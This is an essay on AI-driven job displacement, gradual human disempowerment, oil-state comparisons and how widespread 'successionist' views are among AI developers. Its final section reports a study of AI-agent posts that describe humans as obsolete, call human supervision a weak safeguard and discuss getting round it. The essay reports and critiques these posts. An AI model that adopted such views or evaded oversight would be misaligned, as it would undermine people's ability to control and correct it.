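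The optimistic case therefore depends on AI staying scarce. But high prices encourage manufacturers to make more chips, and a company can copy a finished model for almost nothing. If the price of an hour of AI halved every year, the $10 ceiling would fall to 63 cents in four years. Shortages of electricity or chips could slow the fall, as could new uses for AI if people found them as fast as companies added computers.

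Horses also had a comparative advantage, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because most of the work they could do no longer paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them and vote for subsidies, so their prospects depend partly on what they own and whether governments still listen to them.

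### Cheaper goods and lower pay

A low wage matters less if everything is cheap. Someone who earns $1 an hour for eight hours has $8 a day. Suppose living costs $40 a day, of which $25 goes on things AI could help to make and $15 on rent and energy. If AI cuts the $25 to a tenth, the total falls to $17.50, still more than twice the day's wage. Rent and energy might also go up, because data centres need land and electricity too. This worker could cover living costs only if rent and energy became much cheaper as well.

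The formula doesn't cover work that customers want a human to do. Few people would pay to watch robots play football, and many patients will prefer a human nurse. This preference could support a lot of jobs, but only if customers have money.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that about 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. They expect the workers' share to drift towards zero if AI can replace nearly all human labour. Total wages would also depend on how much the economy grew. If workers' share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same if the economy grew tenfold, but halve if it grew only fivefold.

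Kulveit and colleagues also include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. If AI could do every part of designing a bridge except the final inspection, designs would become cheap, more towns would order bridges, and inspectors' pay would rise. But as AI took over more tasks, more people would compete for the few that remained, and pay would fall towards what a machine would cost.

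### New jobs

The usual reply is that new work has always appeared. In 2018 about 60% of American workers did kinds of work that didn't exist in 1940, according to research by the economist David Autor and colleagues. AI is already creating some demand for new work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

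New jobs may also take longer to appear than old ones take to disappear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that this is normal. It follows jobs in US Census records at existing firms and at firms founded after 1978, and finds that each group of new firms kept about 80% of the jobs it started with. Early job losses at existing firms therefore don't show that the optimists are wrong.

But earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complicated work around them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could learn the complicated work too. A company that invents a new kind of job would then compare a person with an AI before filling it, and the wage formula would apply from the first day. Marc Andreessen's belief that human wants have no limit doesn't settle this, because the work those wants create would go to whichever does it more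 cheaply, a person or an AI.

### Young workers in 2026

The most discussed evidence that AI is already displacing workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

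Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The firms mainly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs and did not dismiss more of them.

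Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
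| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero difference. Adjusting for education matters most, but the effect of doing so is hard to interpret. The adjustment corrects a distortion if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but if AI is best at what people learn at university, it removes part of AI's own effect.

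The payroll sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. In a government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work more than AI for the fall in the share of new hires who are junior. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in that share. But the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home, so researchers who measure only one factor can attribute the other's effect to it. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained,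 but AI's shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Lambert and Schindler's remote-work explanation is plausible. A new analyst learns by asking the person at the next desk, and a manager working from home can't easily see when the analyst is stuck, so remote work makes hiring beginners a worse investment. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and identified juniors by role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

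The two causes could also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and suggests that remote work had already split office jobs into pieces that a machine could handle. Managers who used to explain tasks in person now had to write them down, as they would need to for a language model.

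Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead, using the US government's monthly household survey. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they counted those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but it still hadn't risen significantly.

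This result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the programming figures but isn't unemployed. She may well be worse off, but she still has a wage, which she wouldn't have in the full-displacement scenario.

### Employers who buy AI

At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level staff numbers grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. The figure comes from a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs, reported in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). It is good evidence that a firm can spend heavily on AI and still want entry-level staff. But it doesn't show that AI caused the hiring, because growing firms tend to buy more of everything. These firms may also have taken customers from rivals that then hired fewer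 people.

French job vacancies look worse. According to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), the credit insurer Coface and a partner research group compared occupations within the same sector and found that vacancies had grown 12.4% less since ChatGPT's release where exposure to AI was ten percentage points higher. The shortfall was 14% for jobs that required less than a year's experience and 16% for jobs that required more than four, a difference that isn't statistically significant. If that pattern is right, experience protects French workers less than it seems to protect Americans. But the comparison measures vacancies, not employment, and Coface doesn't claim to have isolated AI's effect.

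Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly described the work as either standardised or requiring judgement. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the work required judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Before the experiment, the managers had said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners more than their hiring of experienced people, though they expected both to fall. Managers can be wrong about their own plans, but their answers fit the wage formula, under which people keep an advantage where AI is relatively worse.

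### Why these studies can't test full displacement

Most of these studies compare people in jobs exposed to AI with people in less exposed jobs. If AI could do everything, every job would be exposed and there would be nobody to compare with. A fall in everyone's wages could leave the gap between the two groups unchanged.

Workers also still do things that AI can't, even at the companies that use it most. According to IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究*, which relays a report by The Decoder, AI agents at Anthropic had logged six times as many working hours as the human staff by August 2026, and juniors' share of new technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. Anthropic was still hiring people, though it admits that it isn't typical.

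Steady wages wouldn't settle the question either, because in Kulveit and colleagues' model wages rise before they collapse. Good pay in 2026 is therefore consistent with a future of plentiful work and with one of almost none. A better test would be an occupation in which AI can do the entire job for less than a living wage. Economists could see whether people who left it found other work that paid as well, and whether they kept finding such work as AI improved.

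### When governments don't need people

Someone without a wage could still live on a pension or a basic income if the government kept paying it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would reliably do so. In their theory of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as institutions come to need them less. They argue that governments have had reasons to treat people well because, like the would-be dictator in Scott Alexander's example, governments depend on workers and soldiers who can refuse. Governments also need taxpayers and officials. They built schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and capable soldiers.

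If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws that few people could follow. Protest would be weaker if the police could predict it and no officer could refuse to break it up. All this could happen just because each company and ministry chose whatever worked best at the time, without any AI plotting against anyone.

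Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect that once AI can do most human work, "powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in regular people", as happens in countries that depend on oil. The main worry is this loss of incentive, rather than some people being richer than others. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, says its main point is that society will have less incentive to care about humans when factories and data centres matter more than workers. Drago and Laine deny that this is inevitable,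 and want stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically useful.

A reason to serve people can weaken without disappearing. Governments in rich democracies still court pensioners for their votes, and voters support care for severely disabled people who will never pay tax. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and police officers who have parents of their own. Nobody knows how well such sympathies would protect a whole population if the people who owned and ran the machines no longer depended on that population.

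*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people losing their jobs would still have votes and savings for some years and could use them to slow AI down.

### What oil states show

In an earlier version of the argument, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares advanced AI to coal and oil because only very rich organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. The comparison fits oil better than coal, because oil needs far fewer workers. Britain employed more than a million coal miners around 1920, and they had great political power because they could stop the supply.

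Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that older differences between countries could explain this, and they found no such effect when they followed the same countries over time. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross responded in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenues that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on who collects the revenue.

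Some oil states provide for their citizens. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and government jobs and charges them no income tax, but in 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament. That resembles the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people have an income but little power. Equatorial Guinea, where a small elite took much of the oil money and most people stayed poor, is closer to what Drago and Laine fear.

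Norway is the usual counterexample. It found its first big oil field in 1969. It taxes oil companies heavily and saves the proceeds in a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. So a country can serve its people well even when it receives enormous wealth that few of them produce.

But Norway had been a democracy for decades before the oil arrived, and the state still needs its people to staff the hospitals, pay most of the taxes and serve in the army. The oil fund is also too small to replace their wages. It holds roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or $10,500 a person. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if the state no longer needed its people.

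The oil comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Kuwait's rulers still need people, at least to guard the palace, and AI could remove even that need.

### Owning a share

Many defenders of markets would rather have people own part of the AI economy than depend on government payments. Workers who own shares through their pensions would gain as companies replaced labour. Someone with $50,000 in shares that rose tenfold could draw $15,000 a year at 3%, the rate Norway uses for spending from its oil fund. But in the United States the richest tenth of households own about nine-tenths of the shares, and people with no shares would get nothing. Free trade in AI wouldn't spread ownership by itself, because people who can't earn money can't save to buy shares.

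Hans Moravec wanted to close this gap by taxing robot companies, and some libertarians accept a minimum income for their own reasons. The best market objection is that a government that pays everyone's income has power over them because it can threaten to stop, and the threat is worse when nobody can earn a living elsewhere. Andreessen objects to a basic income partly because of this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues agree that taxing AI to support people gives the state economic leverage over them. Government ownership of the AI companies could be worse still, because the same officials would control people's income, the machines and the police.

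Giving people shares outright would avoid some of this. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Inflation was ruinous, and many people sold their vouchers cheaply. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would have prevented that, but a strict libertarian would have to oppose it because it restricts free exchange.

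Owners need courts and police to protect their shares, so even with private ownership, people need a government that takes their interests seriously. They have the best chance of securing both shares and such a government while employers still want their work and governments still want their taxes. Norway already had an elected parliament when it found oil. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers before it had courts that could protect their ownership.

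## How many people hold these views, and how the views spread

People will find it harder to secure shares and a responsive government if those who build AI think humanity should make way for it. Journalists and critics disagree about how many of them hold this view. Calling the view "fringe" can mean that few people hold it or that its supporters have no power, but even a few supporters could matter a great deal if they run leading AI companies.

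### The "Worthy Successor" meetings

Daniel Faggella has held invitation-only meetings about his idea of a worthy successor. He held one in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He told the reporter that the event was about "posthuman transition" rather than AI that would forever serve as humanity's tool.

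That September, Faggella held another event at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Sigal Samuel attended and describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy. Faggella's talk drew loud applause. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that humans didn't need to survive. He reasoned that AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them, and said he was "okay with it" on "the cosmic level."

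Not everyone there agreed with him. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through the change. Some guests were transhumanists who hoped to preserve some version of humanity, and some didn't call themselves successionists. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

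Samuel concludes that this is "not a fringe view" and that it is becoming highly influential. Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that the view is still rare, at least outside the room. The meeting is good evidence that one researcher at a leading company would accept human extinction, and that others in the industry are willing to spend an evening discussing it. It doesn't show what share of the industry agrees, because Faggella invited people to a meeting about replacing humanity, and they weren't a representative sample. If 10,000 people worked on the most advanced AI and only 1% held the view, that would still be 100 people, enough to fill a hall. Attendance doesn't prove agreement either, since Carson and Samuel also attended.

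Samuel was allowed to name only the keynote speakers. That rule probably made the other guests more candid, but it means readers can't tell how senior the cheerful researcher was.

Vox also lists powerful people who have associated themselves with effective accelerationism. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Guillaume Verdon's chip company. But many people used the label loosely, and Marc Andreessen, who is also on the list, expects humans to stay in charge. Counting everyone who used the label would greatly exaggerate the number of successionists.

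### Cheerful apocalyptics

In a 2025 essay for *The Wall Street Journal*, excerpted on Slashdot, David A. Price called people who are calm about AI replacing humanity "cheerful apocalyptics". Price first came across the view in a post by Richard Sutton, whom he later interviewed. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. (Most parents wouldn't, but they do want the police to be able to stop a grown-up child who is attacking someone.) When Price asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

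Press coverage made these views sound like a conspiracy. Landymore's headline is *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but in the article he writes that some of them are "pretty okay" with humanity's replacement, which is weaker than hoping for it. Sutton has also never kept his opinion secret.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who goes to AI researchers' parties and interviews them off the record, has probably spoken to a wider range of people than came to Faggella's events. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a "smaller group" she found who are indifferent to AIs running things or would even prefer it, a view she calls "successionist-lite". Qureshi lists the more common motives Sun found: hope for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". Sun thinks the smaller group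 still matters because so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs could affect everyone.

Other observers report larger numbers, but often of people who hold a different view. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo wrote that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Those people accept human obsolescence in government, and many may do so because they fear extinction. *Why I am not a successionist* reports an impression that "a large fraction" of the AI safety community would choose a sufficiently aligned AI over humanity's own descendants. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls the wish for replacement "fairly widespread" in Silicon Valley.

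Torres thinks the word "successionism" leads to undercounting because it leaves out people who hope to become posthumans themselves. Anyone counting must first decide how to classify people like Sam Altman. In 2017, as The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* recounts, he wrote that people could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Samuel's definition wouldn't include someone who wants to merge, but Torres's wider category might.

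### Where "5 to 10%" comes from

People often repeat the claim that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept humanity's replacement. The figure most likely comes from two estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, which appear in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humanity should go extinct because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% would accept extinction because AI will be morally superior.

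AI Frontiers presents these as Critch's own estimates and describes no sample or questionnaire. Critch estimates that 10% accept extinction for moral reasons and only half as many, 5%, for social Darwinist ones, so the figures aren't the two ends of one range. The total is 15% if the groups don't overlap and 10% if everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one.

In an earlier post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch expected that if the economy gradually stopped serving people, 1–10% of humans would tolerate it until they themselves were dead. This is a prediction about the whole population and doesn't measure what AI developers think now.

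Another 5% figure, easily confused with Critch's, comes from a real survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the forecasts of AI researchers who had published peer-reviewed work. According to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), 2,778 researchers responded, and their typical estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5%. (The 19% that Salib and Goldstein cite is the mean answer to a differently worded question, pulled up by a minority of very high answers.) The survey answers don't show how many researchers would find replacement acceptable, since someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may be horrified by it.

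Researchers will answer survey questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 97% of respondents answered some version of one type of question that mentioned extinction, and 95% answered some version of the other. If a survey of the same size asked whether human replacement would be acceptable, and the true share who thought so was 5%, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points.

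The bigger problem is honesty. Michael Druggan, who worked at xAI, announced that he was no longer employed there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy", according to AI Frontiers. Others may have learned to keep quiet. Pollsters have a method for this, in which each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell what any one person's yes means, but the researchers can still work out the total:

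true share = 2 × (share who say yes) − 1

If 5% hold the view, about 52.5% will say yes. But with 2,778 respondents, the privacy widens the margin of error to about 3.7 points, which is too wide to distinguish 5% from 2%.

Samuel writes that most people are "definitely not okay" with being replaced. This is her own judgement, though she is probably right. A poll would have to word the question carefully, because people would answer "Should AI replace humanity?" very differently from "Could our descendants one day be partly artificial?"

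### What podcast guests argue about

Another approach is to examine what prominent people say in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, on which Verdon was once a guest. The models also sorted the premises behind those conclusions into definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values.

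Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 106 as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. Opposing speakers differed mainly over what AI will do and why. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the danger, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks they can't control superintelligence forever. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. If many guests had welcomed replacement, conflicts over values should have been much more prominent.

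Disagreements about jobs were also mainly about forecasts and causes. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether a few people will get most of the gains and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, including whether the benefits are worth the disruption. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection.

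This evidence is also limited because Fridman chooses his guests, and the totals count conclusions rather than people, so one talkative guest can add many. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, and the models filled these in on the assumption that each speaker's argument was coherent. Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers, but they couldn't know what a guest privately believed. A guest who would accept a successor but argued only that AI is safe might look the same in the results as one who wouldn't.

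### Kulveit on why the ideas spread

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies selection to successionism itself in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He treats ideas as things people copy from one another, so an idea's fitness is how well it spreads, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

Kulveit thinks ideas can spread by relieving cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who work on advanced AI have heard the argument that humans couldn't control minds much more powerful than their own. They are building such minds anyway and want to think of themselves as good people. Kulveit lists other sources of discomfort, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and the wish to be on the winning side. Centuries of useful inventions have also taught people to expect progress to be good.

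The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of this discomfort at once, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and the loss as an inheritance. Nobody has to design the belief. People recombine ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, Moravec's mind children and the claim that history has a direction, and they repeat the combinations that best relieve the discomfort. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to the work, and to grow as human-level AI approaches. But he calls successionism a less common response than beliefs such as that the risk is low or that the good guys had better get there first.

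Kulveit's theory explains the spread of these ideas better than their origin. Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humans in 1988, when human-level AI was far off and its builders had much less to feel uneasy about. Kulveit can accept this, because he counts Moravec's writing among the raw materials for later arguments. Researchers could test the theory by interviewing engineers before and after they join an AI company, and comparing them with equally well-informed people who don't build AI. If Kulveit is right, the engineers' views should shift further in favor of succession. He offers no such data.

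Ideas also spread because famous people post them, whether or not the ideas comfort anyone. Elon Musk's post about a "biological bootloader" had 5.61 million views and about 20,000 likes when Torres reproduced it. That is one like for every 276 views, and people can like a post without agreeing with it.

### Does this explain opponents away?

One reader of Kulveit's post objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. The same reader thought someone could write nearly the same post about the AI safety movement, and would have preferred three separate posts covering, in order, how ideologies spread, the case against successionism, and how successionism spreads. Another reader recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. This reader thought that clearly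 wasn't the main reason most thoughtful people fear AI, and doubted that Kulveit's explanation of successionism was any better.

Kulveit conceded part of this. He has similar concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread, and agreed that he should have used several examples. But he thought readers would miss the point of an abstract theory without a case study. He also said that explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. That makes such explanations useful in a dispute, but they can't help anyone tell true beliefs from false ones, because they tend to weaken both.

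His better reply was that the arguments for succession don't persuade the people best able to judge them. He said that hardly any philosophers endorse these arguments in the forms he describes, and that those who examine the reasons find clear mistakes. That is mostly fair, though Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu come closer to endorsing them, in their answers to Bernard Williams, than he suggests.

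Neither a psychological motive nor a financial one settles whether a belief is true. But Kulveit's account gives AI builders a reason to check any theory that makes them heroes, and everyone else a reason to ask for the arguments behind it.

He does give some counterarguments in an appendix. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. Another is that people could first become much wiser, individually and together, and that choosing to hand over the future then would be very different from letting competition determine the outcome.

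### Posts by AI agents

Kulveit also points out that language models can now pass on such ideas. An AI persona that claims to be conscious may persuade users to protect it, while companies train their products to seem harmless. He expects this to produce mostly mild talk of partnership and cosmic evolution.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, found some much harsher talk about humans on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts. Their data, from April 2026, contains about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents. They searched it for general claims about humans and used the language model GPT-5.1 to classify them. Of the 5,248 claims it classed as about competence, independence, friendliness or morality, 53% were negative claims about competence, which often described people as slow, forgetful or unable to understand.

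Xu and colleagues ran a separate search for hostility to humans and grouped the small set of posts they found by theme. In posts about obsolescence, agents described humans as an outdated standard of intelligence, held back by biology, and imagined futures that had "optimized out" people or removed their intellectual authority. In other posts, agents called human supervision a weak safeguard and discussed ways to get round it.

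The study doesn't show how common the obsolescence theme is. Xu and colleagues found it by searching for hostile words and reading the results, and didn't report a count. Even the broader search for general claims about humans drew its candidate sentences from only about 1.4% of all posts. The posts also don't show what the agents want, or whether they want anything. Some agents may be playing characters that their human owners gave them, and language models are trained on a lot of science fiction about robots that despise people.

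Xu and colleagues also checked whether agents pick up insults from one another. They found 36 posts that used words like "meatbags" for humans and had received comments. Commenters used the same kind of word under 11 of those posts, and five of those commenters had never done so before. They don't claim that the posts caused this. Language models often repeat words from the text they are answering, so the result means little unless we know how often agents repeat other unusual words.
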